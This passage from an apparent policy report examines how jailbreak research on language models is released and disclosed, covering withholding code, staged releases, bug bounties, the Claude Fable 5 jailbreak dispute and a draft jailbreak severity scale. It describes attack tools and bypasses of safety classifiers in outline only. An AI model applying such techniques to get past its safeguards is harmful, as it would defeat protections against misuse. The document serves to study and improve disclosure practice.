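Researchers who decide against a full release can withhold part of the material, limit who gets access, or change when and how they publish. They often combine several of these safeguards. The table gives a rough judgement of each safeguard when applied to an attack tool, based more on reasoning than on measurement.

| Safeguard | Whom it stops | Whom it hinders | Cost to the researchers |
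|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the method only in outline | People who can't work out the missing steps | Defenders who don't get the details privately | Low, unless they test whether the gaps matter |
| Removing harmful outputs | People who want the answers but won't run the tool | Readers who want to check that the attacks worked | Time to read and redact the files |
| Giving artifacts only on request | Casual users | Defenders without a recognised employer or university | Vetting requests, possibly for years |
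| Delaying publication | Everyone who would rely on it, until the date | Defenders who got no private warning | Another group may publish first |
| Releasing in stages | People who need the strongest version, until the last stage | Defenders who need it too | Watching for misuse between stages |
| Publishing a defence with the attack | Attackers whose targets adopt the defence | Hardly anyone | Extra research |
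| Using a restrictive license | Organisations that obey licenses | Companies that want to test their own products | Low to write, high to enforce |

### Withholding the attacks but releasing the tool

Some researchers publish a tool but withhold the attacks it has produced. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) presented a program that writes jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a gap for any harmful request. They promised to make the code and models public but to send the templates only to researchers with a verified educational email address. They considered the added risk small because handwritten templates already worked well and any determined team could use similar techniques.

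The email rule stops only people who would have pasted in a template but can't or won't run the program, since anyone else can make new templates with the public code. The rule also excludes a company's safety engineer and the moderator of a small forum, but a student who wants to harass someone has the right kind of address. Checking where people work or study takes little effort, but it doesn't reveal what they plan to do.

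Harry Owiredu-Ashley, the independent researcher who wrote *ADVERSA*, withheld the exact prompts that succeeded and the descriptions of two of the study's five harmful objectives. Other researchers can ask for this material. He argued that the exact wording could help attackers without benefiting research much, since the general strategies were already in the literature. But the paper's list of released items includes a large model trained to write attack prompts without refusing. The withheld prompts came from only four successful conversations, so an attacker with enough computing power to run the model would probably get more from it than from the prompts.

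In *The Trojan Example*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planned to keep the attack templates and code for the jailbreak tool TrojFill public under an open-source license. Once the paper was accepted, they would remove explicit harmful content, such as malware code and detailed instructions for physical harm, from the public version. They gave reviewers everything, including the models' harmful answers, so that reviewers could check the claimed success rates.

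This kind of redaction does fairly little harm to science, because a later researcher can run the code and get new answers. It protects only against people who want the answers but wouldn't run the tool themselves. Timing also matters, because the preprint linked to the repository with the unredacted files, and any reader could apparently have opened them before the redaction. Researchers who want only reviewers to see such material have to keep the link out of the public version.

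### Leaving out parts of the method

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, withheld more when it published its new attack in February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) explains the main idea but includes no code or attack strings. It also leaves out details that make the attack more efficient and stable, as well as jailbreaks that people had found by hand. The two companies whose systems the Institute attacked learned of the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it with the Institute and began work on defences.

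The Institute also tested whether the omissions made the attack harder to build. Davies and colleagues watched experienced research engineers try to build it from the public paper, and concluded that this takes substantial further research and development. That is better evidence than in the other release statements, where withholding is only assumed to help. However, the Institute was assessing its own decision, and the impact statement omits how many engineers tried, how long they worked, how far they got, and whether they used AI systems to write code.

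Davies and colleagues think publication still does more good than harm. They argue that the attack exploits basic properties of the classifiers that guard language models, so no vendor can simply patch it, and that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar ideas already. As a defence, they recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. A company that didn't take part in the tests can learn this from the paper, but without the code it can't easily find out whether its own monitoring would catch the attack.

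### Delays and stages

Delaying a publication stops everyone who would rely on it, whatever their skill, but only until the delay ends. A delay therefore reduces harm only if someone uses the time to address the weakness, for example by retraining a classifier. Meanwhile, defenders who haven't heard about the weakness stay exposed to anyone who finds it independently.

In a staged release, researchers publish a weaker version first and decide later about the stronger ones. The best-known case is GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a small version but held back the full model, the training data and the code. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others or write phishing messages. It released the larger versions later.

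The security company Endgame, which became part of Elastic later that year, responded within a week. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* credits OpenAI with setting a precedent and starting a public discussion, but also describes the main criticism, that outsiders who can't examine a model have trouble telling whether its makers picked only their best results. Endgame's researchers expected that states could reproduce the full model anyway, but they still didn't want to give it to every unskilled person on the internet. They also noted that nobody can take back a dangerous model after releasing it.

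Releasing a tool in stages lets researchers stop before they have published everything, which helps when publication is irreversible. A text generator can be released in smaller versions first, but an attack tool may not have a weaker version that is still useful for testing. Researchers also learn little from the first stage unless they can see misuse. Misuse of the rewording tool would be hard to see, because a reworded post that passes the filter looks like any other post.

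### Endgame's principles and the value of a paired defence

Endgame had faced the same question about its own offensive research, and its researchers drew four principles from those releases:

- Discuss the release with people who have no stake in it.
- Follow established disclosure rules, with early notice to those affected and generous time before publication.
- Expect public criticism and welcome it as a check.
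- Give other researchers the benefit of the doubt when they decide to release or withhold something.

Outsiders can point out worst cases that an enthusiastic team has overlooked, and consulting them may take only a few meetings. For the rewording tool, the group could ask a forum moderator or someone who has been a target of organised abuse. Giving other researchers the benefit of the doubt is harder, because a careless decision can look the same from outside as a careful one made for confidential reasons.

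Endgame also published a defence with every attack technique. Its researchers released software that learned to alter malicious programs until a machine-learning detector no longer flagged them, along with the best defence they knew. The detector they attacked resembled commercial products but didn't copy one, and they argued that real attackers had much easier ways to avoid detection. They also released EMBER, a dataset and malware detector that other researchers could attack. They accepted that revealing a detector's inner workings could help attackers, but thought it more important for defenders to understand its weaknesses.

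These justifications depend on the tools being a poor choice for real attackers. They would be weaker for a toolkit like FAR.AI's, which could break a popular chat service for less than $100. A paired defence also has to work, and it can't protect a forum that has nobody to install it. Liu and colleagues present external safety filters as an immediate protection against TrojFill, but in their tests the filters typically lowered its success rate by less than 5%.

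### Licenses

A restrictive license works only on people who would obey it or whom the owner could find and sue, which rules out a harasser with an anonymous account. It can easily stop people with legitimate uses, because large companies have lawyers who read the terms. For example, Li and colleagues at Scale barred commercial use of their jailbreak prompts, which might keep a company from testing its own chatbot with them. A license does give researchers grounds for acting against a business that openly sells their tool as an attack service, but it adds little protection on its own.

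### Can attackers rebuild what researchers withhold?

The usual objection to withholding code is that a skilled attacker can rebuild it from the paper. AI systems have made this much easier. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreak attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Overall, the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the original papers had reported, with a mean difference of 0.26 percentage points, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the reported rate to 20 points above it.

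The agents could consult existing code for 22 of the attacks, including TrojFill, but rebuilt the other eight from the papers alone. Those eight succeeded about 86% of the time on average, according to the published results, compared with 90% in the original papers. The lack of public code would have given vendors very little protection against them.

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PIXJAIL*, got a similar result for attacks on image generators. Their agents reproduced 11 attacks, four of them without official code, with an average error of 2.1%. Researchers from the same Shanghai institute worked on both projects, so the two are not independent.

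These results apply to papers that explain their methods fairly fully, and Fang's team chose only papers that reported results on one of two common test sets. Davies and colleagues deliberately left gaps, and neither project tested whether agents could fill such gaps. Withholding the code therefore gives little protection if the paper explains everything else, but deliberately publishing only an outline may still help.

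Fang and colleagues published their own system too, and acknowledge that it may make misuse easier. Running such a system takes much less skill than rebuilding an attack by hand. The objection that attackers can rebuild what is withheld used to concern mainly skilled attackers, but it now extends to some of the less skilled people whom withholding was supposed to stop. One group's release can also undo the effect of withholding by many others.

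Withholding can still reduce harm when attackers don't bother to rebuild what was withheld. The earlier evidence on ordinary software suggests that many criminals prefer ready-made tools, and anyone who rebuilds a program must still set it up and pay for the queries. None of the release statements by Yu, Owiredu-Ashley, Liu or Davies measures how many people withholding deters.

### What defenders and reviewers lose

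Withholding code also makes it harder to test defences and check results. Fang and colleagues had agents rebuild five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The code added about five percentage points for two of the attacks but almost 49 for another. The researchers chose some of the five because those attacks had shown especially large gains, so the average probably overstates how much code usually helps.

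A weaker copy of a withheld attack tool is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can still use a tool that works two thirds of the time, but a vendor that tests its model with that tool will underestimate the weakness and may think it has fixed a flaw that the original attack would still exploit. Withholding the code from the public therefore does less harm to defence if the affected vendors get the original privately.

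Reviewers can also see the code in confidence, as they did with TrojFill, but this doesn't help scientists who later want to compare a new defence with earlier ones. They have to ask the developers for the material, and a small team may stop answering requests after a few years. MLCommons shows its unpublished attacks to authorised auditors, which requires an organisation that can keep the material secure and decide who qualifies.

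Withholding code may also count against researchers professionally. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 50 papers, mostly on attacks that use diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. One of its eight questions for assessing a paper's quality is whether the paper comes with code or another reproducible artifact. A group that withheld its tool for good reason would do worse on that question, as it would have in Lent and colleagues' survey.

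### Which safeguards suit the rewording tool?

The rewording tool is most useful to defenders as code, so the university group could privately give the platform the code, the 5,000 posts and their scores, and publish its finding with an outline of the method. Reviewers would see everything in confidence. The group could wait to publish until the platform had retrained its classifier, and advise other platforms not to rely on the filter alone.

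The group can't give the code to everyone who claims to run a forum, but it could run the tool for the hundred small forums. Each forum would submit its classifier, learn what share of abusive posts got through, and receive correctly labelled examples for retraining. The group could confirm each request through the contact address on the forum's website, which works better here than asking for a university email. But the group would have to keep the service running after the project ended, and some of the examples might leak and work on other forums with the same classifier.

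This combination would preserve most of the tool's defensive value. Its main weakness is that a stranger might rebuild the tool from the outline. The earlier invented numbers show how much this matters. When retraining stopped only 30% of the attacks, full publication prevented 780 attacks over the year and enabled 1,880. If withholding stops a share $w$ of the newcomers' attacks and the platform still acts after 4 weeks, then

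$$\text{net attacks prevented} = 780 - 1{,}880 \times (1-w)$$

Publication then does more good than harm if $w$ is above about 59%. If the outline lets newcomers get 10 posts a week past the unrepaired filter instead of 50, $w$ is 80% and there are 404 fewer attacks over the year than if the group had stayed silent. Telling only the platform would result in 780 fewer attacks than silence if the platform acted just as quickly without publicity, but other platforms and forums would learn nothing.

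If someone rebuilds the tool from the outline and publishes it after 26 weeks, so that newcomers attack at full strength from then on, the year would end with 324 more attacks than if the group had stayed silent. That is still far fewer than the 1,100 more that full publication at the start would cause, but the tool would have to stay private for about 38 weeks for the group's publication to do more good than harm within the year. If an AI agent can turn the outline into working code in half an hour, the tool won't stay private that long. The group can check this before publishing by giving its draft to a coding agent and seeing whether the agent produces a working tool.

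## How does advance disclosure work when a flaw cannot be fully fixed?

Giving the platform the rewording tool in private helps only if someone there reads the report and acts on it. In coordinated disclosure, the vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the problem and fixes it. Both sides then publish the details on an agreed date, with advice on how users can protect themselves. The later steps depend on the fix, so the procedure is much harder to follow when a vendor can reduce a weakness but not remove it.

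### From the first report to the fix

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs. Lent and colleagues mention one in llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. The university group should therefore first check whether its weakness lies in the software around the classifier or in the trained model.

Many models come from small teams with no security department to report a flaw to. For these, Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the researchers who published the model or opening an issue on the site that hosts it. Email is safer for reporting a working attack, because anyone can usually read the issues on such sites. If there is nobody to contact and criminals would probably use the flaw once it was public, a researcher can limit disclosure to a computer emergency response team (CERT) or a trusted group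 of defenders.

It is less obvious what a report on an attack tool should contain. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026, which covers ordinary software flaws, asks researchers to report one vulnerability at a time. Anthropic pays only the first person to report it, and pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. Under such rules, the 5,000 reworded posts would probably count as one vulnerability, which is sensible because 5,000 separate reports wouldn't help anyone. The group should send one report that explains the common cause and includes the tool, some of the posts and the success rate.

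Anthropic also tells researchers to avoid tools that generate substantial traffic. An automated search for attacks can easily do that, so a group following rules like these may have to ask the vendor before running its tool at full scale.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports under this policy within three business days. An acknowledgement doesn't protect users, but it helps a researcher judge whether waiting longer does any good. Without one, the researcher can't tell whether the vendor is working on the problem or never saw the report.

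A flaw in a chat model can be harder to reproduce than an ordinary bug, which an engineer reproduces by running the same input on the same version of the program. The model may refuse a prompt three times and answer it the fourth, and the vendor may have changed the model or its filters since the researcher's test. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence. A useful report includes the model's version, the date, the settings, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded. Even if the vendor reproduces the answer, it may disagree about how serious it is.

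Lent and colleagues use LAION-5B, a huge public dataset of images, to show why a flaw may have no simple fix. Its creators took it offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, but other organisations had already trained models on it. Changing a few lines of code couldn't remove what those models had learned, so each provider had to decide whether to retrain its model or accept the risk. Disclosure was still useful because it let the people affected make an informed decision.

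A partial fix can also look complete, because a retrained classifier may block all 5,000 posts and still miss most new ones from the tool. Before either side announces a fix, the group should ask to test the classifier on posts the platform hasn't seen.

### Several vendors and no obvious end to the embargo

When a jailbreak works on several companies' services, a coordinator can work with all of those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) does this for software. Its staff take the report, arrange fixes with the affected vendors, help set an embargo, and publish an advisory once the fixes are available. This prevents any single vendor from keeping the finding secret indefinitely.

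CERT/CC has also handled jailbreaks. Its 2025 notice described two that affected up to eight vendors. A shared publication date is important in such cases, because the first company to describe its fix may show attackers how to attack the others. But a coordinator can't make vendors agree that they have a flaw, as DeepSeek's reply to that notice showed. It also can't reach everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so at some point it has to publish while some users are still exposed.

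When a flaw can only be partly fixed, it is unclear when the embargo on publication should end. If the researcher promises to wait until the weakness is gone, a vendor can prevent publication by doing nothing, and even a vendor that tries hard may never finish. If the researcher and vendor agree on a fixed date instead, the attack may still work when that date arrives.

A fixed date seems better, as long as the researcher decides separately what to publish on that date. The university group could agree to publish its finding and its advice to other platforms after 90 days whatever happens, and withhold the code for longer if most attacks still succeed. The platform would have a deadline, but missing it wouldn't immediately give harassers the tool.

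### Two disclosures that led vendors to act

Lent and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) as an example of coordinated disclosure that worked for a language model. Carlini and colleagues reported the vulnerability to OpenAI and released their paper after the company had responded and mitigated the risk. They stated this in the paper, so readers could see that OpenAI had been given a chance to act.

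The circumstances were more favourable than with most jailbreaks, because a company has a strong commercial reason to stop people from copying its model, while jailbreaks mostly harm outsiders. OpenAI also controlled the service, so it could protect the model without waiting for customers to install anything.

The UK AI Security Institute's disclosure of its boundary-point attack is more relevant to flaws that cannot be fully fixed. The two affected companies had begun work on defences before the Institute published, and the Institute tried to extend this head start by withholding the code and some details.

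### What the companies offer researchers

Such cooperation depends partly on whether a vendor wants reports of this kind. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods found three approaches among 264 AI vendors. Some explicitly welcome reports of AI vulnerabilities, some have policies that don't mention them, and others exclude them or offer no reporting channel.

What the policies cover matters more to a researcher than Piao and colleagues' categories, so the study also compared the policies with 1,130 recorded AI incidents and 359 research papers.

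The incidents mostly involved harmful content, while the policies and papers focused more on technical weaknesses. Many reporting channels therefore seem poorly suited to the failures people record most often, though an incident database will leave out attacks that nobody notices.

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers that offered specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted get free access to a model for testing and can submit reports at any time. Anthropic sets the payment with an internal rubric.

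Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but without Anthropic's consent they may not reveal a jailbreak, even a resolved one, or details of the questions, models and safeguards. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

Anthropic has raised its maximum bounty but narrowed the subject. It offered up to $15,000 in an earlier programme for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and up to $25,000 in a later programme that also concerned CBRN weapons. The current programme concentrates on biological threats, so a researcher with a jailbreak for chemical weapons has no obvious claim to a bounty.

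In 2026, Anthropic also opened a programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It is on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. The programme's terms are much more open, as the table shows. The table's entries for this programme and for OpenAI are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| | Anthropic, biological | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, CBRN |
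|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Accepted applicants |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None | Bounty |
| NDA | Yes, even after a fix | No | Yes, covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Telling other affected vendors | Not clearly allowed | Allowed | Not clearly allowed |
| Publication | With the company's consent | After agreeing the timing | With the company's consent |

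Anthropic's general bug bounty policy excludes other jailbreaks from the programme but gives an email address for reporting them. The policy supports researchers' right to publish once Anthropic has confirmed in writing that they can, and lets them report similar flaws to other vendors. It is unclear whether these terms, or the promise of a reply within three days, apply to jailbreaks sent to that address.

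Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. These programmes cover problems such as stolen data and access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI refers researchers to a safety email address, from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. Neither option has a place to describe the jailbreak method, and neither guarantees a response.

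Published safety grades don't capture these differences well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. That category covers much more than reporting channels, so a researcher with a jailbreak to report can learn little from the grade.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a researcher should keep a powerful jailbreak secret until the affected company has had time to respond, but they object to secrecy agreements that continue after the fix. In older computer security practice, an embargo lasted a few months, and researchers could privately tell others who were affected. Under the current agreements, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be unable to warn the others after reporting it to one. Governments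 and the public also can't find out how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them.

A company could argue that it can rarely fix a jailbreak the way it fixes a software bug. Publishing a prompt remains risky after the company has blocked it if a slightly altered version might still work. This is a better argument for keeping the exact prompts secret than for stopping a researcher from saying that the safeguard failed. Permanent secrecy also leaves customers unaware of a weakness that the company may never fully remove.

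Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality agreements that cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected vendors. The set period is especially important when a flaw may never be fully fixed, because researchers who had to wait for a full fix might never be able to publish.

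The companies also grade the reports themselves, usually with rubrics that researchers can't see. They have an incentive to call a successful jailbreak minor because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has contacts inside them, but he and Barton-Cooper say that companies still dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Both write from the researcher's side, and a company might have good technical reasons for a lower rating, but outsiders can't check those reasons without the rubric.

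Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This is a reasonable objection to a strict 90-day deadline or to paying a separate bounty for every prompt. It is a weaker reason for refusing detailed reports, since a company can use them to measure a weakness and limit the damage while the longer work continues. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks allows a higher rating when there is no near-term mitigation.

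Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that legal liability also discourages vendors from replying. A company that records a report creates evidence that it knew about the danger, and someone could use that evidence to sue it for negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024, and note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability before backing away from it. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show why any particular email went unanswered.

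Poor terms can drive researchers away. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the non-disclosure agreement, and one said signing it was a lot to ask. Online comments don't reliably show how many skilled people refuse to take part. Still, researchers who won't sign may publish on social media instead. Anthropic has also warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some might sell jailbreaks on the black market.

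### Notifying vendors or waiting for them to ask

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a jailbreak method that Rivasseau reported to the three companies whose models it affected. Rivasseau sent reports to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then wrote to individual researchers at the company, using addresses from their papers, and one promised to pass on a detailed report.

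OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its content form on 20 May, and its support staff passed the findings to the responsible teams. Google didn't reply to two reports sent through Gemini the same day. Rivasseau found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, although the company's bug bounty policy already listed a separate address for jailbreaks when the second report was sent.

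By early June, the affected Gemini model was giving shorter and less harmful answers, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that Rivasseau had recommended, which blocks the current version of the attack. Rivasseau would like to think that the report contributed to this but doesn't claim to know. OpenAI was the only company to respond properly through its official channel, and the only one for which the paper mentions no later change. A reply is therefore a poor guide to whether a vendor has fixed anything, and a researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether a later change was a deliberate fix or a coincidence.

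Rivasseau delayed publication to give the companies time. The preprint appeared in September, more than three months after the May reports, a longer delay than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend. It still contains a statement that the findings are not being released for now, presumably left over from an earlier draft. The code will stay private until it is "useless and mitigations are appropriately in place".

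 That condition has no date attached, and if the weakness is hard to remove, it may never be met.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, took the opposite approach with an automated jailbreak tool. They didn't notify the vendors of the commercial models they tested, and they released the code, its library of attack strategies and its starting prompts. They gave three reasons:

- The harmful requests came from public benchmarks that vendors already know.
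- The strategies came from published research.
- They were withholding the full collection of successful attacks.

Any vendor whose model the researchers tested can ask them for the attacks that worked on it, along with the model version, test dates and configuration.

The first reason is weak because a vendor that knows the harmful requests doesn't necessarily know which prompts get its model to answer them. The second is stronger, and *ADVERSA* relied on a similar one, but a program that combines familiar strategies can find prompts that no vendor has seen. The third offers little protection because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, users can generate their own attacks with the released code.

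Answering requests also helps only vendors that hear about the paper. Even if every strategy was already public, Alotaibi and Ahmed could, with little effort, have sent each company a short message with the code a few weeks before releasing it. The companies could then have run the tool on their own models before the release. A long delay is harder to justify for known techniques, particularly if the vendors don't respond.

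Alotaibi and Ahmed intend to notify vendors before submitting any future paper that includes previously unreported attack structures. An automated tool may produce such structures without its developers noticing, so someone would have to examine the successful attacks before deciding there was nothing new to report.

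## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and by whom?

Developers mostly judge the severity of a jailbreak themselves, and they have no agreed scale. A researcher deciding whether to publish, a vendor deciding how fast to respond and a government deciding whether to step in can therefore judge the same prompt differently. In June 2026, such a disagreement took one of the most capable AI models off the market for almost three weeks. Its developer, Anthropic, then drafted a severity scale, and an industry body has since published a similar one.

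### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for dangerous help with hacking.

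Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past those safeguards within days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the jailbreak more or less by accident on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

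It is unclear how many jailbreaks officials had heard about. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) mentions calls from at least five other companies, and CNAS refers to reports that several companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

The accounts of 12 June also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut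 off everyone that evening.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

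### How serious was the flaw?

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He said the jailbreak got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

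Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen in a demonstration were simple and already known. It later reported that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. The statement of 12 June had not mentioned any exploit code, which was a significant omission because Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 treat writing exploits as high-risk.

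Anthropic's idea of a "safety margin" helps explain why it could call this a jailbreak and still consider it harmless. The company sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within this margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

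Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. The blogger thezvi argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the finding was not a jailbreak. Techzine also called the flaw minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

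The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself was not dangerous, because a prompt that worked on easy vulnerabilities might also work on difficult ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. The administration seems to have worried about what the technique could unlock. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it described only repeated the reported cases on other models and did not include harder code.

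Factors other than severity probably mattered too. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, when officials were already unhappy about who had access to Mythos. Three days after the suspension, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough to resolve the dispute. A severity score wouldn't have repaired the relationship between Anthropic and the administration, but it could have shown both sides that they disagreed mainly about how much the technique unlocked.

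### How Anthropic's draft scale works

In early July Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
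|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Nothing that existing tools can't already do | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
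| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that produces results impressive to an expert hacker but requires a rare talent for prompting would score high on gain and low on ease. Gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the model lists a hundred supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those three.

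Let $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ be the scores for gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The calculation is then

$$\text{initial level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{band}(G + B + W + D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

where "band" converts the total into a level. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Adding the scores suits a scale on which each level is several times worse than the one before, because adding points then corresponds to multiplying the underlying risk. A jailbreak that is both more powerful and easier to obtain therefore gets a much higher level. The drawback is that once the gain is above zero, a point for publicity counts as much as a point for danger. A modest trick that everyone knows could receive the same score as a powerful one that few people have.

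Assessors can raise the initial severity level but can't lower it. They can raise it if they think the calculation understates the real risk, for example when a jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known ones. A single output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can also justify a higher level, even if the technique that found it is narrow and unreliable. The rule against lowering the level prevents a developer from scoring a jailbreak as high and then finding a reason to call it medium, but the developer can still give low scores in the first place.

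*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises some of the examples in Anthropic's appendix. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, an old attack that slips commands into a website's database, gets CJS-0 if it resembles what common tutorials show.

### The same output at different dates

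Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in very widely used logging software. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, perhaps the maximum of 4. If the technique worked only on this one vulnerability, its breadth score would have been 0, which would have kept the total down. But assessors may raise the severity level for output like this, an unknown critical flaw in software used almost everywhere.

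Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0. The level would be the same even if the prompt worked every time and was on every hacking forum. The model behaves as it did in the first case, but attackers now have other ways to get the result.

This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, which applies only within one assessment. A new assessment starts from the tools available at the time. A level should therefore come with a date, and a researcher who relies on an old level could overestimate or underestimate the jailbreak's severity.

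The moving baseline resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. It makes sense for deciding how urgently a vendor should act, since blocking an answer that attackers can get elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But a low score doesn't mean the world is safer. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0 that day, even though attackers would have gained a great deal.

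### How the CNAS axes differ

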